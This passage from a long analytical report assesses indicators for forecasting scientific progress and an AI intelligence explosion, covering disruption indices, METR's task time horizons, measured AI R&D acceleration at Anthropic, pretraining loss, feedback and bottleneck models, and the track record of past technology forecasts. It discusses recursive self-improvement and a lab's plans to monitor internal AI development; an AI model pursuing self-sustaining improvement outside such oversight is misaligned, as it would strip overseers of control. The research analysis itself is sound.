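It runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when nobody cites the references at all.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated an index of disruptiveness for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell partly because the number of ordinary papers grew. Even if the measurements are correct, they don't mean that major discoveries became rarer.

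Missing data may explain much of the fall. If a database has lost the reference list of the paper in the example, all eight later papers that cite it seem to cite none of the older works it references. The two that cite only the older works drop out of the calculation, and the index rises from 0.4 to 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the reported decline to entries whose references are missing. In its random sample of papers and patents that had no recorded references and an index of 1, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work in the original documents.

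*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a regression that controls for works without references. These works scored 0.69 higher than others on the disruptiveness scale, which runs from −1 to 1. After removing that effect, the average paper still scored about 0.013 lower in 1969 than in 1945. This decline is statistically clear but small, both on that scale and compared with the distortion from missing references.

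Citation habits can also lower the index. If three of the six authors who cited only the new paper had added a citation to one of the older works, perhaps because a reviewer asked for it, the index would have been (3 − 5)/10 = −0.2, even though the new paper would have been just as original. Reference lists have grown over the decades, and Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that this growth biases comparisons over time.

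Park and his colleagues tried to allow for this by reshuffling citations at random while keeping each work's date, number of references and number of citations the same. Real papers were less disruptive than the reshuffled ones, and the gap widened over time, which suggests that longer reference lists are not the whole explanation. But a paper with no recorded references scores 1 in both versions, so the reshuffling doesn't correct for missing data.

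### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen used scientists' opinions instead of citations. They showed researchers at leading universities pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important, then calculated how often each decade's discoveries were chosen.

Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, above those of later decades. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries were rated slightly higher than earlier ones. The number of scientists and the money spent on science had grown enormously, so Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing much less for the same effort.

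An advantage of this method is that experts can recognise important ideas that were never patented or were rarely cited. But the survey can't show how much more important one discovery is than another. It is also a poor measure of total progress, because the Nobel committees recognise only a few discoveries a year. If the number of great discoveries doubled, most of the additional ones would never enter the comparison. Older discoveries have also had longer to prove useful, and the committees often wait decades before awarding a prize. A survey based on prizes would therefore detect an acceleration long after it had begun.

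### Indicators tested as predictors

Other researchers use papers and patents to make predictions they can check. Christopher Magee's research group used a technology's position in the network of patent citations to try to estimate how fast it improves. A patent is central in this network if many chains of citations pass through it. For each technology, the group averaged the centrality of the patents that its own patents cite. Technologies that draw on central patents may improve faster because they benefit from advances in many other fields.

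*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports a test of the patent measure on 30 technologies with known improvement rates. The correlation between the measure and the logarithm of the yearly rate was 0.8, so the measure accounts for about 64% of the variation. The typical error is about 40% smaller than it would be if every technology were assigned the average rate. These figures come from the technologies used to fit the equation, so errors on new ones would probably be larger.

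Unlike cost trends, the method is useful for a technology with patents but no price record. It estimates a typical yearly rate but has no forecast horizon, so anyone forecasting for 2040 must assume that this rate will continue.

Through its FUSE programme, the US intelligence research agency IARPA sought earlier warning of new technical capabilities by looking for patterns in papers and patents that signal their emergence. *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* (Murdick, 2010) presented the programme to prospective researchers. IARPA wanted software that would monitor all disciplines in several languages and nominate promising areas for analysts, with supporting evidence.

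The accuracy figure that IARPA publicised comes from a later programme, ForeST, which drew on FUSE's work. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers forecast the answers to over 700 questions about science and technology, and their forecasts beat the benchmarks by "up to 40%". That figure is a best case and measures human judgment, so it doesn't show whether FUSE's automated indicators could predict anything.

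Models that predict links between research topics have a clearer record. In 2023 Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network of about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers on AI. They tested methods for predicting which pairs of concepts that had never appeared together would do so within one, three or five years. The best methods had AUCs above 0.9, far better than chance, but a rule that picks pairs of popular concepts would also beat chance.

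A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose one pair in a thousand becomes linked. A model with an AUC of 0.9 might flag 80% of the pairs that become linked and 17% of the pairs that don't. Among a million pairs, it would find 800 of the 1,000 new links and raise about 170,000 false alarms.

Newer tests measure how well AI models predict the content of research. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) gives a model the scientific record up to a fixed date and has it predict which researchers will work together, what earlier work they will use, what they will contribute and how much attention their work will receive. This is a hindcast, so it is fair only if the model was trained before the papers it has to predict appeared.

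*Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* uses 4,760 real scientific events in several disciplines, each dated relative to what the model could have known. Models could often pick a plausible research direction from a list, but they did not reliably predict whether it would succeed. This difference matters for forecasting a singularity. Research activity, such as which topics researchers will study next year, is much easier to predict than what the research will achieve.

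### How AI changes the counts

AI has probably made the number of papers a worse guide to progress. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied authors on three preprint sites. After authors appeared to start writing with AI, they posted about a third more papers on one site and over half more on the other two. Polished writing also became a less reliable sign of good work. The researchers inferred AI use from the text, and authors who adopt it may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

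In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. AI may not have caused all of the difference in output, since more productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Still, the narrower range of topics shows how papers and citations could increase sharply without science advancing equally fast in all areas.

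A jump in publications in the 2020s is poor evidence of an approaching singularity, because an AI-assisted solution to a famous open problem and a routine article generated in an afternoon each add one paper to the total. AI could also affect the disruption index, for instance by making long reference lists easier to compile.

Research productivity is less vulnerable because it compares effort with a result outside the scientific literature. It can also account for AI, since spending on computing counts as research effort just as salaries do. If AI made research much cheaper, crop yields or chip density would improve faster for the same spending, and the long decline in research productivity would reverse. To count as evidence, the reversal would have to last several years and appear in several fields, because new drug approvals per unit of research effort recovered for a while after 2007,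 before current AI systems existed.

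## Measures of AI capability and of AI's contribution to research

An intelligence explosion would require AI systems that improve AI, so the most direct indicators measure what AI systems can do and how much they speed up the people who build them. Ordinary test scores are poorly suited to this because they stop at 100%, and a rise from 50% to 60% can mean different things on different tests. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure with a familiar unit and no upper limit.

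### The task time horizon

A model's task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a given success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they could, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. AI agents then make six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

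p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% horizon, because p is one-half when t equals h. METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 80%. With k = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two and a half hours. Its 99% horizon would be six minutes, but METR doesn't publish 99% figures because estimating them would require many more tasks, all very short.

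A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon can still fail at tasks that people finish in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and an employee who already knew the code would usually be faster.

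In the first data set, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days (roughly seven months). By the end of that period, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed the same when METR kept its old figures for the earliest models, but recent models were improving faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the revision, puts the recent models' doubling time at about 3.5 months, which means tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

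In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about one working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### How the choice of curve decides the date

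METR fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to the data for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Growth has sped up since then, so that comparison no longer establishes which curve fits best.

A small difference between curves can greatly change a forecast. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every later doubling takes equally long, the horizon after three years is about 20 years of full-time work. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it is about three years of work. If each takes 10% less time, the doubling times add up to 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of the third year. With constant doubling times, the third doubling comes after nearly 11 months, about a month later than if doubling times shorten and a month earlier than if they lengthen.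 The estimates are too uncertain to reliably detect a difference that small.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how well several curves, including hyperbolas, predict data that the researchers held back. The group found that three of four metrics accelerated at about the time when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and began to use more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A single straight line best fitted the fourth metric, which came from a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

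As with world output, the acceleration could be a single jump rather than part of a hyperbola. It coincided with one change in method, which makes a jump more plausible. The metrics are also less independent than they look, because developers train their models on the kinds of tasks that several of the tests contain.

### When models outgrow the tasks

In May 2026 METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires tasks that the model often fails. Suppose a model still completes 70% of the longest tasks, which take people 16 hours. The fitted curve then puts its 50% horizon at 28 hours if the curve's steepness, k, is 1.5, at 37 hours if k is 1, and at 54 hours if k is 0.7. The tasks provide little evidence about which value is right, because none is long enough for the model's success rate to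 fall to 50%.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's November update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Estimates are cheaper than timed attempts, but any consistent error in them biases the measured time horizon. If people overestimate the length of very long tasks by a margin that grows with task length, a steady trend will look like an acceleration.

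### Progress inside Anthropic

The horizon measures what AI systems can do, but not whether they are speeding up AI research. METR examined that question inside Anthropic for its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied internal test scores, training records, code output and surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

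METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

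The estimate relies partly on three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. A forecaster using only public data might therefore have missed the acceleration for months.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think either could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI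 to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls in which people judged their own work, and it is six times the measured change in the pace of progress.

METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

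Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but other forecasters can make only limited use of an indicator that only one company and its invited reviewers can see.

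Anthropic has its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that its models had not reached this point. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The threshold allows either kind of evidence, but relying on expectations makes the announcement partly a forecast.

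### Pretraining loss

OpenAI proposed a different indicator in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and it would be zero for a perfect predictor. If the model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, is 4.

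OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on the company's own code. METR used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power.

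The factor of seven doesn't mean that AI progress became seven times faster. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models became far more capable in that time, but the gains came mainly from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. The new rate therefore looks fast partly because the earlier one was close to zero.

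The loss also depends on how a developer splits text into pieces and which text it tests on, so figures from different companies aren't directly comparable. OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small, and Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Yudkowsky raised the more basic problem that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A fall in loss is good evidence that pretraining is improving, but forecasters can't use it to date anything else without knowing the loss at which that development would occur.

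### When faster research would sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research without causing an intelligence explosion. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if each round of better software brings the next round sooner, even though the easiest improvements have already been found.

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let A be the efficiency of the software, and suppose that every doubling of the total research done so far multiplies A by 2^r. Then

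growth rate of A = c·A^(1 − 1/r)

where c is a constant. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, and growth speeds up. With r = 2, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the whole infinite series takes about 3.4 years. With r = 1, growth continues at a steady rate. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

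Bloom and his colleagues' β equals 1/r, so their estimates imply that r is 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the whole US economy. The two values are far apart, on either side of 1, and neither is for AI software.

The estimate of r for AI depends heavily on what counts as research input. If software efficiency and the total work done by researchers have both quadrupled, r is 1 when only that work counts as input. But AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and if total input including experiments has grown 16-fold, r is only 0.5. AI companies keep most of the necessary data private. Even a good estimate from the past might not last, since r should fall as software approaches the limit the hardware allows.

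In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of the same problem, whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Bottlenecks in research

So far AI does only part of the work, and the rest can hold everything back. If AI makes a share s of the work f times as fast, and the steps have to follow one another, the total speed-up is

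1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

A project with 50 days of coding and 50 days of running experiments takes 100 days. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 6.25 + 50 = 56.25 days, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even if the coding were instant, the project would still take 50 days, half the original total.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 8 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
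|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

By the same formula, making about 55% of the work 12 times as fast would double the overall pace. The self-reports at Anthropic could therefore be accurate for the tasks staff had in mind and still be consistent with METR's estimate. They could also be too high.

The formula assumes that people can't replace slow work with fast work. But a researcher who can produce code quickly might write a more careful simulation and run fewer experiments. Kwa (2026) used this possibility to interpret Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of the job and the other half were a strict bottleneck, nobody would have had a use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests some substitution.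 If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and coding accounts for half of the result, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as fast. But his argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. One commenter on the note reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones only about as often as before, which would mean that most of the extra code goes into ideas that fail.

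A randomised experiment avoids some of these assumptions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. It also covered only one well-defined task, so participants did not have to decide what was worth working on, which may be the main constraint in real research.

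*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post about another of Cunningham's models, points out that AI systems might do research on their own and still run into diminishing returns sooner than people do. A company would then use AI for the first improvements and people for the rest. Many models of an intelligence explosion avoid this limit by assuming that AI automates all of the research. As the bottom row of the table shows, the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 20 if people still do 5% of the work, but it has no such limit under full automation.

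### Open problems solved by AI

Unlike benchmark questions, open problems have no known answers for a model to memorise, and in mathematics experts or software can check a proposed solution. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

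The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can make a central contribution to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. Estimating a rate from such results is much harder. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of the seven by the end of 2025. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of a solution in any given year is about 4%, so the proof is some evidence that the rate has risen. But one solution in one year is statistically compatible with any rate from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

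METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gathers longer series that run to August 2026 and looks for a change in slope around January 2026.

| Series | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August | Sharp |
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June | Sharp |
| Combinatorics preprints per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July | Sharp |
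| Ben Green's 100 open problems in mathematics | Just under 2 solved a year, 2019–2025 | 3 solved in full or in part by August | Possible |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | Similar | None |

Counts of security flaws show the clearest acceleration, but measures of the flaws' importance have grown more slowly. Reports of severe flaws rose less than reports of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly recorded flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose 10%. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw, so the number used in attacks could still catch up.

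Lists of problems in mathematics have other weaknesses. Most are short, and their remaining problems may be harder than the ones already solved. Paul Erdős left a much longer list, but METR could date the solutions only roughly. METR's series shows a rise in 2024 that it could not explain and a larger one in 2026, when AI solved many of the problems. The results also depend on which problems people try to solve and how much they spend on computing. A company that spends ten times as much could solve ten times as many problems without any improvement in the model.

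For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant series are those tracking the efficiency of algorithms, and METR found no clear acceleration in them. One comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as little time as possible. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. Five of the improvements came from AI, but they account for a fairly small share of the total. This puzzled METR, because AI systems had set records on several optimisation problems. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. That would fit the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic, but the secrecy can't be confirmed from the public series.

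### Benchmarks and real work

These indicators consist almost entirely of tasks with checkable answers, unlike much of a researcher's work. METR found in its original time horizon paper that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work that their scores dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In a METR study published in March 2026, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

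Epoch AI tested newer models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Because the index doesn't reflect this gap, it is a doubtful guide to how soon either model could replace a researcher. However, the sample is small, and Epoch both supplied and graded the tasks.

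In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can score each attempt, which few open-ended tasks allow. If so, benchmark trends will overstate progress while this kind of training dominates.

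Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar view from data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. He argues that the real research tasks AI completes are much shorter than METR's horizons suggest, and that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Usage data can also understate progress, because staff give better models harder work, so the success rate on assigned tasks can stay flat while ability rises. A fixed set of real tasks avoids this bias if the same graders apply the same standard to each new model.

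The gap matters most for the feedback condition, because choosing which experiments to run and recognising an important result are open-ended tasks. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. If that happens, the share of research left to people should shrink, and the company's rate of progress should rise well beyond the doubling that METR estimated.

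## Scored collections of past technology forecasts

METR's time horizon and the other AI measures are too new to have a long forecasting record. But the target dates of many technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s have passed, and several groups of researchers have counted how many of those forecasts came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the reported success rates range from 14% to 76%, and much of this spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

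### Expert panels in the United States and Japan

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), from the American think tank RAND, was the first published study to use the Delphi method. Experts answered a questionnaire separately, saw an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answered again. This procedure keeps a forceful speaker from swaying the group. Gordon and Helmer approached roughly 150 people, and 82 took part, about half of whom worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and each answered four questionnaires.

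Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist thought a scientific breakthrough had a 50% chance of happening, then reported the median year and the range covered by the middle half of the panel. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the range was 1972 to 1988. Some medians were unstable. The median for drugs that control personality moved from 2050 to 2000 between two rounds, after Gordon and Helmer reworded the question. They did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, and they acknowledged that such a study cannot uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

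Later assessments of the RAND forecasts vary widely. In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) reviewed his own study and listed 13 accurate forecasts, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation, and five big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), an informal check that RAND published, also found many hits, but noted that the panel had not expected world population to reach 8 billion until 2100. It had reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

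Gordon picked the examples in his two lists in what he called a cursory review, so their 72% success rate may not be representative. Using a fixed scoring rule, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted only 11 successes among 61 forecasts from the same study, or 18%. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to another early Delphi forecast, from 1969, and found that it had been too optimistic and that many of them had lost faith in the project.

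Japan has the longest record of technology forecasting surveys. Its government has run one about every five years since 1971, each looking 30 years ahead. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports on the first five, which contained 4,320 topics. In 2009 twelve expert panels rated each topic as fully, partly or not realised, and they rated about 70% as at least partly realised. The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to establish. A topic forecast for 1985 but realised in 2005 therefore counts the same as one realised on time.

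The 70% also depends heavily on the middle category. Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the results of checks made about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
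| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate of the fifth survey is 68% if partial realisation counts and 10% if it doesn't. Full realisation fell from 28% to 10%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the experts got worse. Later surveys asked more often whether a technology would be in widespread use, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often chose "partly realised". They can be generous with that category. One 1992 topic was that scientists would clarify the link between thought and the activity of neurons, and in 2009 the assessors judged it partly realised.

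The Institute for Future Engineering's newer *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) found a similar total, with about 70% of 1,596 topics at least partly realised. The topics came from the fifth to seventh surveys and included some from the fifth that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. Assessors first looked for press releases and news reports, then asked experts about the unclear cases.

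The surveys often repeat a topic, so they also show when its forecast date keeps receding. In 1977, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In the 2009 survey, they expected it to reach general clinical use in 2032, so the forecast date had slipped by 39 years over a 32-year period. Some topics arrived earlier than forecast. In the 1992 survey, experts placed 46 life science topics after 2010, but judges counted 29 as at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics arrived early.

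### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate these forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate.

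The judges rated cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business among the best forecasts, and months-long human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives among the worst. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields exceeded 50%. Albright suggests this is because the capability of these technologies was already rising steadily in 1967 and their cost was falling. If so, the result would support forecasting from the cost trends described earlier. However, with 100 forecasts across nine fields, each field has only about eleven on average, so judging one or two differently can change a field's rate by about 10 or 20 percentage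 points. The result also does not show that Kahn and Wiener extrapolated those trends.

Unusually, the book also gives a rough idea of how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that, for each innovation on the main list, a responsible person could argue for a great likelihood of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. A second list contained 25 "less likely" possibilities, at even odds give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reasoned that they must therefore have given each item on the main list more than an 83% chance. If so, they were extremely overconfident, because about 45% of those forecasts came true. He acknowledged that the wording allows a weaker reading, and Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the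 future.

### Forecasts gathered from many documents

A single book or panel may be unusually good or bad, so other researchers combined forecasts from many documents. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied about 300 such forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those reaching further. They tested nine attributes, and only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later.

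Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in 2012 and then carried out the 2018 study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. For that study, her team extracted 769 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. Using the same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates if there was one, Mullins found that 35% succeeded. There was no clear difference by horizon, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

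This is compatible with the sharp drop that Fye and her colleagues found, because that drop was between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones, and the 2018 sample contains nothing shorter than ten years. The rule also becomes more lenient as the horizon grows, with a window six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a 30-year forecast. Forecasters may therefore keep the same success rate while missing by more years at longer horizons.

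Forecasts about the economy did worst. Only 17 of 91 (19%) succeeded, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, a fairly weak method in this sample, which may explain part of the low success rate. The poor record still matters here because forecasting an economic singularity requires forecasting the economy.

Mullins also compared the forecasts with random guessing, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. She assumed that every event happens at some point in a 59-year period and that all dates in it are equally likely. For a forecast 18 years ahead, the 30% rule allows a window of about 11 years, or roughly a fifth of the 59 years. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but this doesn't follow for expert judgment, which succeeded only 17% of the time in her main analysis. Her test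 could only detect methods that were significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being any better. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was not convinced by the random baseline. A forecast that past trends will continue would be a harder baseline to beat, especially for slow-moving quantities such as population.

The most favourable record comes from military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted if someone had tested and qualified a complete system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. The scientists could give partial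 credit, but most forecasts scored 0 or 1, and the average was 0.76.

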